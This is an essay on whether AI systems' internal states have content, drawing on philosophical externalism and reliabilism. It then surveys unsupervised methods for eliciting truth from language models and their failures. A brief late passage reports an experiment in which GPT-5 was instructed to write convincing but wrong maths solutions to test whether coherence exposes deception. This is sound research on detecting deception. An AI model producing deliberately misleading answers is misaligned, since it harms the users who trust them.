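If success required one particular structure, successful systems should come to resemble each other. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that larger and more capable networks are converging in this way, on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each network represented as most similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the best scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether this showed weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

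Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size, whatever the networks have learned. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, though networks still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours. The planetary networks are a small counterexample to the stronger claim, since Liu and colleagues obtained two different representations from the same orbits by changing how much of the past a transformer could use.

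Letcher and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents trained to reach positions and agents trained to reach speeds yielded nearly identical models in a task where a car must climb out of a valley. However, those agents had all acted in the same simulated valley and could test their expectations against it. Networks that learn from the same recorded data may agree partly because they reproduce its errors, as weather models trained on ERA5 reproduce its excess drizzle.

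## The view that links to the world decide

Externalists think that a belief is about something because of its relations to things outside the system, and that whether it is a reliable guide to those things also depends on such relations. The system may have no way to inspect these relations. Similarly, the needles of a fuel gauge and a clock can point in the same direction, but one shows how much petrol is in a tank and the other shows the time because of what moves them, and nobody could discover this by studying the needles alone.

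This combines a claim about content with a claim about reliability, and a philosopher can accept either one without the other.

### Causes and mistakes

The simplest externalist theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this fails with the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If both cats and crumpled paper cause the state, then it means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person was right. Whatever caused a mistake would become part of the state's meaning, so no mistake would be possible. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a learning system's states got their content this way, its perfect accuracy would only reflect the fact that it couldn't be wrong.

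Jerry Fodor tried to separate the right causes from the wrong ones by asking which depend on which. Crumpled paper can make people think of cats only because cats make them think of cats. If cats stopped having this effect, paper would stop too, but cats would still have it if paper stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this proposal to a book Fodor published in 1987. The proposal correctly picks out cats as what the mental state is about, but Fodor still has to explain why the dependence runs in that direction without assuming that the state already means "cat".

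Fred Dretske started from information instead. In his account, a state of type $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if

$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

as long as certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. If squirrels start ringing them too, it no longer does. But a state can't indicate something that isn't so, which leaves no room for false beliefs. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" doesn't indicate a full tank, but its function is still to indicate the fuel level, so it can be wrong.

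Dretske saw a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen. But their function could equally be to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, in which case they worked perfectly.

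Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can always learn another sign of low oxygen, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could be about instead of low oxygen. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is fixed then. Many neural networks stop learning while people are still using them, because engineers stop adjusting their parameters when training ends. Whether the rain network's 0.9 is about rain or the radar record is therefore the same problem Dretske faced, and his solution doesn't clearly resolve it.

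### The frog and the fly

Most theories of content that appeal to functions explain those functions through selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, most of these theories define a trait's function as the effect that explains its selection in the recent past. The selection must be recent because functions change. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but their flippers no longer have the function of flight. Because a function comes from history, something can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart does.

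The standard test case for these "teleosemantic" theories is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. Some state of the frog's visual system triggers this response, and philosophers disagree about what that state means.

Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the frog that uses the state, its prey-catching system. Snapping helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she thinks the state means, roughly, "there's frog food". It can mean this without being a very reliable sign of food, as long as it was right often enough to keep those frogs fed.

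Karen Neander puts more weight on what causes the state. She thinks it is about small, dark, moving things, because those set it off and the frog's eyes can't detect nutrition. This fits better with mainstream vision science, in which an animal represents an object's visible features before any invisible ones.

Suppose a frog in a pond snaps at 90 flies and 10 drifting seeds. Later, in a laboratory, it snaps at 100 plastic pellets. How often it is right depends on the theory:

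| What the state is about | Right in the pond | Right in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes it | 100% | 100% |
| Small, dark, moving things | 100% | 100% |
| Frog food | 90% | 0% |

The frog behaves the same way whichever theory is correct. Someone has to decide what its state is about before calculating its accuracy, so the score can't show which theory is correct.

Both accounts have problems. Neander's implies that a frog with a stomach full of plastic has made no perceptual mistake. Millikan's seems to make the content too specific. A snap also failed to help if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so it is hard to see why the content doesn't include "healthy" and "no crow".

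Paul Pietroski also objected to Millikan with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some colour-blind kimu a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy seeing that colour. They climb a hill each morning to look at red things, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state doesn't mean "red" but something like "fewer snorf this way", even if no living kimu has seen a snorf or could recognise one. Millikan accepts this conclusion. Pietroski replies that a kimu would walk up to a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf.

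### What training is supposed to supply

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply these theories to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world independently of anyone's interpretation. Such a state, they say, must carry information about something in the world, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Learning can do this selecting, so the system doesn't need to have evolved.

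They think a language model easily meets the first condition, because the people who wrote its training text had dealt with the world. This link is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though their link to it is also indirect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe direct evidence of such information in Llama-2, a family of models trained only on text. Researchers recovered the locations of cities and landmarks by probing the models' internal activity.

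The information condition is easy to meet, however, because every effect carries some information about its cause. The selection condition is harder to meet, since pre-training directly rewards only the prediction of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later phase, preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and engineers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If people prefer accurate answers, this process favours internal states that carry the information needed to produce them. Those states then have a function that depends on how the world is. A model with such states can still give false answers, just as a heart can fail to pump.

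More tentatively, they argue that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so it can be more efficient for a model to track the situation than to memorise the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT. Researchers found the internal states that encode whether a square holds the current player's disc or the opponent's, and when they switched one, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. This suggests that the model uses those states. But Othello has strict rules and a small board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains.

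Their theory implies that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor enough for content, which weakens the robot reply to Searle. The robot SayCan, for example, uses a language model to break instructions into steps. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer robot systems that learn from images, language and actions together. Selection in those systems can favour internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

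The theory also implies that no score computed from a system's outputs can establish that the system has content. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random parameters that happen to match those of a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that this "Swamp LLM" has no content, because nothing selected its states to do anything. Yet it would give the same answers as the trained model, with the same consistency, accuracy and calibration.

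### What critics answer

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a link to things in the world is the only relevant kind of grounding, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to the argument about preference tuning, finding it odd that a fairly minor adjustment to already impressive models could determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressiveness are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content.

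A more serious difficulty is that the frog's problem recurs. People who compare a model's answers reward what they *believe* is accurate. If most of them think that goldfish forget everything within seconds, a model that repeats this will do well. Its internal states may then have the function of tracking what raters will approve rather than what is true. Approval and truth usually coincide, just as food and small dark moving things do in a pond, so the training history doesn't clearly favour either reading. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that a model's states might have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts.

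Another approach starts from words instead of internal states. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) compares ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's message is still about Peano, while the tracks aren't about anyone. His only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

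People also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. If words can refer this way, a language model's lack of experience doesn't stop its words from referring. Whether they refer would then depend on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

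*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) answers that externalism doesn't remove the need for intentions. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but he can still intend to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen had allowed that a speaker might need an implicit intention, of a kind that small children have, to use a word as the community does. They don't claim to know whether models have this intention. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that a history of human use explains how a model's words could connect to the world, but that this explanation leaves much about the connection undescribed.

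Even if the words do refer, that doesn't show that the system has beliefs, since the words in a printed encyclopedia refer to Peano and the encyclopedia has no beliefs.

### The brain in a vat

In 1981, Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always lived in a vat of nutrients, connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. He argued, against the traditional worry, that such a brain would not be wrong about nearly everything. Its word "tree" has never had any connection with trees, so if the word refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer regularly produces the brain's tree experiences. When the brain thinks "there is a tree in front of me", the thought may well be true.

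The same reasoning applies to a rain network. Suppose engineers build a simulated planet with weather statistics identical to Earth's, and consider three networks with the same parameters:

| Where it trained | Data it receives now | What its forecasts are about | Do they match what they are about? | Calibration against the data it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Earth | Rain on Earth | Yes | Good |
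| Simulation | Simulation | Simulated rain | Yes | Good |
| Earth | Simulation | Rain on Earth, at least at first | No | Good |

The right-hand column is the same in every row, so a network's own log is not enough to identify which row the network is in. The link determines what the forecasts are about, and therefore whether they are accurate.

Putnam concluded that a brain that has always been in a vat would be wrong to think "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" doesn't refer to the real vat it is in. But the sentence is also false when an ordinary person thinks it, so his argument doesn't show which situation a thinker is in. It also doesn't cover someone whose brain was put in a vat last night. That person's words still refer to real trees, and their beliefs about those trees are now mostly false.

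Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case between the two. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to other people only by a text screen. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" They argue that his words can refer to the outside world because he has joined a community whose words do. Izzy is nearly as isolated as the vat brain, but he exchanges messages with people who have seen trees. A language model's situation is closer to Izzy's than to the vat brain's.

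### Knowledge without proof

Externalists about knowledge make a parallel claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces process reliabilism to Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" In the basic version in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a highly reliable process and the believer has no reasons to give it up ("defeaters").

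The believer doesn't have to show that the process is reliable. A toddler who sees a dog can know that it is there without any theory of eyesight. Olsson finds reliabilism attractive partly because it explains how someone can know something without knowing that they know it. Reliabilism also stops the regress of reasons that coherentists tried to escape, because a belief can be justified without resting on another justified belief. If a rain network has beliefs, a reliabilist can say that the network knows it will rain, even though it can't prove that its forecasts are any good.

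Vats are also a problem for this view. Someone who entered a vat last night now forms beliefs in a wildly unreliable way, yet seems just as reasonable as before. Many philosophers conclude that justification doesn't require reliability. This may matter less to someone who wants to know whether a system's beliefs are true, since a person in a vat can be reasonable and still be wrong.

It is also unclear which process to assess. Suppose a network's yes-or-no forecasts are right 95 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time in the mountains. A forecast for a mountain town comes both from a process that is 95 percent reliable and from one that is 60 percent reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Anyone who reports a single accuracy figure for a system has chosen which process to assess, perhaps without noticing.

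### The driver and the fuel gauge

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without ever having considered whether it is reliable. It is in fact reliable. One day, she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From the reading and this conclusion, she infers that the gauge is right. She does this for ten days, finds that the gauge was right every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

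Let $g_i$ be the reading on day $i$ and $b_i$ Roxanne's belief about the tank. Her record is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[\,b_i=g_i\,]=1,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It must equal 1, because she sets $b_i$ equal to $g_i$. A gauge stuck at "full" would get the same perfect score.

Suppose she starts 50 percent confident that the gauge works and otherwise thinks it points at random to one of five levels. She was certain to get the same record whether or not the gauge worked, so after ten days she should still be 50 percent confident. If she had checked the tank with a dipstick, a random gauge would have matched the dipstick only one time in five. One match would have raised her confidence to 83 percent, and three matches to 99 percent.

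This is a problem for reliabilists because they seem to approve each step. Roxanne uses one reliable process to read the gauge and another to form her belief about the tank, then generalises from ten cases. On their view, she should end up knowing that the gauge is reliable, but she has plainly learned nothing about its reliability.

In 2002, Stewart Cohen raised a related problem, which he called "easy knowledge". Someone sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. They can then infer that it isn't a white table under red lights. This seems too easy a way to know that, because they never checked the lights. In *Bootstrapping*, Cohen points out that such problems affect any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has justification for thinking it reliable, including theories that base justification on evidence.

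One reply is to require Roxanne to have a reason to trust the gauge before she can learn anything from it. She could check the gauge with a dipstick, but she would need her eyes to read it, and it is hard to see how she could show that her eyes are reliable without using her senses. Some philosophers answer that people have a justification, independent of experience, for trusting perception. Others, including James Van Cleve, accept easy knowledge because they think the alternative is to know nothing.

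Reliabilists can also argue that Roxanne's method is unreliable. If 70 out of 100 gauges work, someone who used the method on all of them would declare every one reliable and be wrong 30 times. But if 99 work, the method is right 99 percent of the time and still can't identify the broken gauge. Its flaw is that it would declare a gauge reliable whether or not the gauge worked. A rule against all methods that can give only one answer would be too strict, though. Everything would seem normal on the first night in a well-designed vat, so under that rule nobody could know that they hadn't just entered one.

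William Alston examined the general pattern in 1986 and called it epistemic circularity. Suppose someone argues that perception is reliable by listing many occasions on which they seemed to see something and it was there. They have to rely on perception to accept these premises. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion isn't one of the premises. Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. He recognised that this doesn't help anyone find out whether it is, since a crystal-ball gazer could check the ball's predictions against the ball and offer an argument of the same form. He later argued on more practical grounds that it is rational to keep using well-established ways of forming beliefs when no alternative can be justified without circularity either.

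A calculation shows what a reading can and can't establish. Suppose the gauge has a 90 percent chance of working, a broken one points at random, and all five fuel levels are equally likely. The gauge reads "quarter full". Then

$$P(\text{tank is quarter full}\mid\text{reading})=0.9\times1+0.1\times0.2=0.92,$$

$$P(\text{gauge works}\mid\text{reading})=0.9.$$

The reading raises the probability that the tank is a quarter full from 0.2 to 0.92 because the gauge is probably connected to the tank. It doesn't change the probability that the gauge works, so it is no evidence of that connection.

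Likewise, a good calibration score against the radar record is strong evidence about the rain network's forecasts of real rain only where the radar has a clear view, and the score doesn't show which places those are. A forecaster that corrects its probabilities using logged outcomes is better off than Roxanne, because the outcomes don't come from its own forecasts, but its corrections still depend on the log being accurate.

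A system's own record can sometimes give evidence that its link to the world is faulty. If Roxanne's gauge jumped from "empty" to "full" while the car was parked, she would have reason to doubt it without opening the tank. She could also compare the gauge with the distance she has driven, which a separate instrument measures. If the two agree for months, that is evidence for both, provided they meet C. I. Lewis's condition that each has some credibility and neither copies the other. People can check a rain network in the same way by putting rain gauges on the ground. They rely on their own eyes to read those gauges, so Alston's circle remains for human perception as a whole, but it gives no special reason to doubt the network.

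## Whether consistency picks out true answers in language models

Language models let researchers test the coherence view. They can take thousands of questions, pick the set of answers that fits together best, and only then check it against an answer key. If coherence is a sign of truth, most of those answers should be correct.

### Searching for a consistent direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues made an early attempt to use consistency to pick out true answers in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses a model's internal activity rather than its outputs. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people will sometimes output common mistakes even if its internal states carry better information. They also thought that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features of a model would.

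CCS has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its internal activity as two lists of numbers.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" list from every "Yes" list, and likewise for "No", so that the ending itself is no longer a clue.
4. Train a small probe that turns each list into a number between 0 and 1. Call these numbers $p^+$ for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ for the "No" statement.

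The probe never receives a correct answer. Training only makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2 .$$

The first term penalises pairs that don't sum to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither number is close to 0. This second penalty is 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 for a pair of 0.9 and 0.1. Geometrically, CCS searches for a direction in the space of the model's activity along which a statement and its negation fall at opposite ends.

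But the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". The loss is 0.01 whether the probe gives 0.9 to "yes, cats are mammals" and 0.1 to "no", or the reverse. Likewise, a labelling that is right about every question has the same loss as one that is wrong about every question. (The losses are exactly equal when each pair sums to 1. Otherwise the second term slightly favours lower numbers, which is no guide to truth.) Burns and colleagues chose between the two labellings by comparing both with the answer key and reporting the better one. This uses very little outside information, but it determines which answers are treated as true. Reporting the better labelling also means that the reported accuracy can't fall below 50 percent.

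They suggested that a system could in principle do without the answer key by using "and". If two statements land at opposite ends, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" must therefore produce a false statement, so the end where it lands is the false end. However, this replaces the answer key with another piece of outside information, the meaning of "and". In the reversed labelling, a statement joined with "and" counts as true whenever at least one of its parts does, which is how "or" should behave. Someone who swapped the meanings of "and" and "or" would find the reversed labelling perfectly consistent.

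With the tie broken, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, across ten sets of questions and five models. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because it had been trained on most of the questions. The models' own outputs were right 67.2 percent of the time after a correction for favouring one answer, and probes trained on correct answers were right 83.7 percent of the time. A direction found with one set of questions often worked on others, even on unrelated topics.

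CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But putting correct answers before the question had much the same effect on the outputs, so the drop may have come from the odd format and not from the model imitating falsehoods.

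CCS had clearly found something related to truth, but perhaps not because of consistency. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the two statements in each pair. PCA has no consistency term, and it was right 70.1 percent of the time.

### What else is consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when a question has an even number of letters, and $p^+=0$ and $p^-=1$ otherwise. Each pair sums to 1 and contains a 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

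The proof doesn't show that a real search would ever settle on counting letters. A simple probe can only find features that are present in the model's activity in a suitable form, and which of these it finds depends on how prominent they are. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to half the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50 percent, and in many runs the probe had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

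In a more realistic version, the prompts included an opinion from a character called Alice, which was again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In another experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies, but the final question in each prompt didn't include her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA was less sensitive to this change.

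In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS failed on pairs of sentences that differed only by a negation, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat". Their probes had very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time, when 50 percent was the lowest possible score. At one layer of the model, the probe gave an average of 0.99 to sentences without a "not" and 0.01 to sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent.

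Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that adding more consistency conditions won't solve the problem. Suppose a probe detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it must sum to 1, just as they do for truth. Requiring a probe's outputs to obey all the probability axioms would rule out some alternatives, but they think this would be far from enough to single out truth.

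Farquhar and colleagues make a similar prediction for a different reason. A model that predicts internet text well probably needs to represent what various people and political groups believe. If a person's beliefs are consistent, a representation of them will pass the same consistency tests as a representation of the truth. This is the old objection that every coherent system has coherent rivals, but here the rivals may all exist inside one model.

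*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed removing the distracting features first, by grouping similar pairs and subtracting averages within each group. But in a later test on maths problems where the prompt mentioned somebody's opinion of the answer, this did not appreciably improve on the original method.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much more success with a method closer to what coherentists mean by mutual support. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for a set of labels that a model can predict from one another. It uses a pretrained model that has had no further training. The score for a set of labels is

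$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims})-I,$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label ("True" or "False"), $I$ is the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts. To calculate each probability, the researchers put the other labelled claims in the prompt and record how likely the model makes each label. The rules about contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, for example.

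The search for a high score works like this:

1. Choose a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another claim, giving preference to unlabelled ones with logical links to those already labelled. The search can also return to a claim it has labelled before.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims involved and keep the one with the highest score.
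5. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.
6. Repeat, then train the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of claims. In the first pair, one claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. The contradiction rule requires one "True" and one "False" in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. The labelling that counts both honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highest on predictability, because it fits how people use the word "harmless".

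The model's knowledge of how people use the words "True" and "False" also seems to break the tie between a labelling and its reverse, because ICM's prompts end with "I think this Claim is", followed by one of those words. When Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

They compared ICM with training on labels from other sources and with CCS:

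| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| GSM8K (solutions to school maths problems) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Alpaca (which of two responses is more helpful and harmless) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

ICM was also about 80 percent accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, which matched the accuracy of training on correct labels. People find this task difficult, and human judges were 60 percent accurate.

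The results depended mostly on predictability. Removing the contradiction rule made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but the rule was crucial on Alpaca. Without it, the search would almost always give every claim the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict. So consistency mainly rules out this trivial solution, and the choice among the remaining labellings depends on what the model learned from text.

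Wen and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with a task designed to be impossible. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better without mentioning this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. Always favouring poems that mention the sun would give perfectly consistent labels that follow a simple rule, but nothing led the model to connect the sun with quality.

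This result partly supports the coherence view. Mutual support picked out mostly correct answers where consistency alone had not, but only for concepts the model already had. That fits C. I. Lewis's version of the view, in which agreement can only strengthen credibility that already exists. Here, that initial credibility came from pretraining on what people had written.

### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual test questions made unsupervised elicitation methods look better than they are. In those tests, truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false claims are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages.

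Because ICM takes a lot of compute, Canavan and colleagues used a simpler, related method that labels each example several times, each time using the model's earlier guesses about other examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. Canavan and colleagues also tested CCS, PCA and a probe trained with correct labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

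To make another feature prominent, the researchers added a sentence to maths problems saying that a professor favoured one of two answers, which they chose at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the more salient a feature is to the model, the more it lowers accuracy.

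The methods also did poorly on statements by politicians and other public figures. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched whether the statement was left-wing more closely than whether it was correct. The exceptions were combinations of many PCA probes.

Unbalanced data caused problems in a task that might matter for computer security. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence would rank above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on correctly labeled number comparisons, which reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. That probe never used the unbalanced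 examples.

CCS might fail when every claim in the training set is correct, because "Yes" is then always the true ending, and subtracting the average "Yes" activity can also remove the information about truth. CCS did get significantly worse when all the maths solutions in its training set were correct. But it did as well as before or better when they were all wrong, although the same reasoning should apply.

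To test how the methods handle unanswerable questions, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling ones to the value judgements. The researchers measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation among the maths solutions, which would be 50 percent if a method treated both kinds of claim alike. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but none of those that worked without labels for the task got above 60 percent, which means their scores were about as extreme for the value judgements as for the maths solutions.

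Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining CCS with training on the easy task. Both helped in some cases, but neither reliably solved the problems. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would want to use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

### Coherence as regularization

If coherence is sometimes so effective, there should be an explanation of when it works. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, treat it as a form of regularization, which means penalising complicated solutions to stop a system from overfitting. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_k$ as

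$$\chi=\sum_{n=1}^{k}\log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}),$$

where the probabilities come from a model called the prior, usually a pretrained language model. This is the logarithm of the probability of giving all the answers together. It is never above zero, and $-\chi$ is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down in the most efficient code based on the prior.

In one example, someone has to guess which sauces a person puts on burgers and fries. The prior gives a 30 percent chance to mayonnaise on both and 17.5 percent to each of four other combinations, including mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Considered separately, mustard is the most likely sauce for burgers, at 35 percent (tied with "other"), and ketchup is likewise the most likely for fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so it is the most coherent answer, at 1.7 bits compared with 2.5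 for each of the other pairs.

Coherence then limits how far a set of answers can do worse on new questions than on ones with known answers. Suppose we check $N$ randomly chosen answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lvert\text{overall accuracy}-\text{accuracy on the checked answers}\rvert\le\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

With 1,000 checked answers and $\delta=0.05$, the overall accuracy of a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe is within 23 percentage points of its accuracy on the checked ones. For a set that takes 200 bits, the limit is 45 points.

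This bound limits the gap between accuracy on the checked answers and accuracy overall, and it applies equally to a coherent set of falsehoods. If such a set gets 10 percent of the checked answers right, the bound guarantees that it will do badly overall. Someone still has to check some answers, though coherence makes those checks more informative.

ICM uses no checked answers, so the bound alone can't explain its success. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model supplies the missing information because it has learned from a great deal of data. They prove that the prior closest to the distribution that generates the data gives the best worst-case guarantee, and they take pretrained models to be the closest available. They only conjecture that maximising coherence without any labels is equivalent to maximising accuracy with this penalty. They also note that the best guarantee doesn't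 necessarily mean the best performance, and they did not compare coherence with other forms of regularization.

The theoretical result depends mostly on the assumption about the prior. Accuracy here means agreement with answers drawn from the distribution that generates the data. For a pretrained model, the data are largely human-written text, so answers that repeat a common mistake may be coherent and "accurate" in this sense but still false. The theory explains why a coherent set of answers should match what the model learned, but whether what it learned matches the world depends on the text.

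Qiu and colleagues respond to the worry that coherence might lead to a conspiracy theory by saying that pretrained models give most such theories a low probability from the start, because the theories conflict with so much else in the data. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their answer seems fair for flat-earth theories but weaker for mistakes that reference books share.

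One of their experiments does suggest that coherence can reveal deliberate deception. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and also solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A much smaller model gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it processed them one at a time, but the probabilities of the honest ones rose more when it processed each group together. Lies about related subjects may be harder to make consistent than truths, although GPT-5 had been told to deceive on separate problems and had no incentive to make its lies consistent.

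### Are a model's answers independent witnesses?

Agreement among answers is much weaker evidence that they are true when the answers tend to share mistakes. Answers from one model may share mistakes because they come from the same parameters, even when each answer is sampled at random.

Suppose a model favors the right answer on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and the wrong answer on the rest, and each time it is asked, it has a 90 percent chance of giving the answer it favors. A single answer is then right 66 percent of the time. If ten independent sources with that accuracy all agreed, they would be right 99.9 percent of the time. But if the model gives the same answer ten times, it is right only 70 percent of the time, because the repetition shows which answer the model favors but not whether that answer is correct.

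As a comparison with ICM, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label each claim in TruthfulQA ten times and trained a Llama model on the majority labels. The Llama model was right 81.9 percent of the time, about ten points less than when trained on correct labels. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, so many of the remaining mistakes were probably ones GPT-4o made repeatedly.

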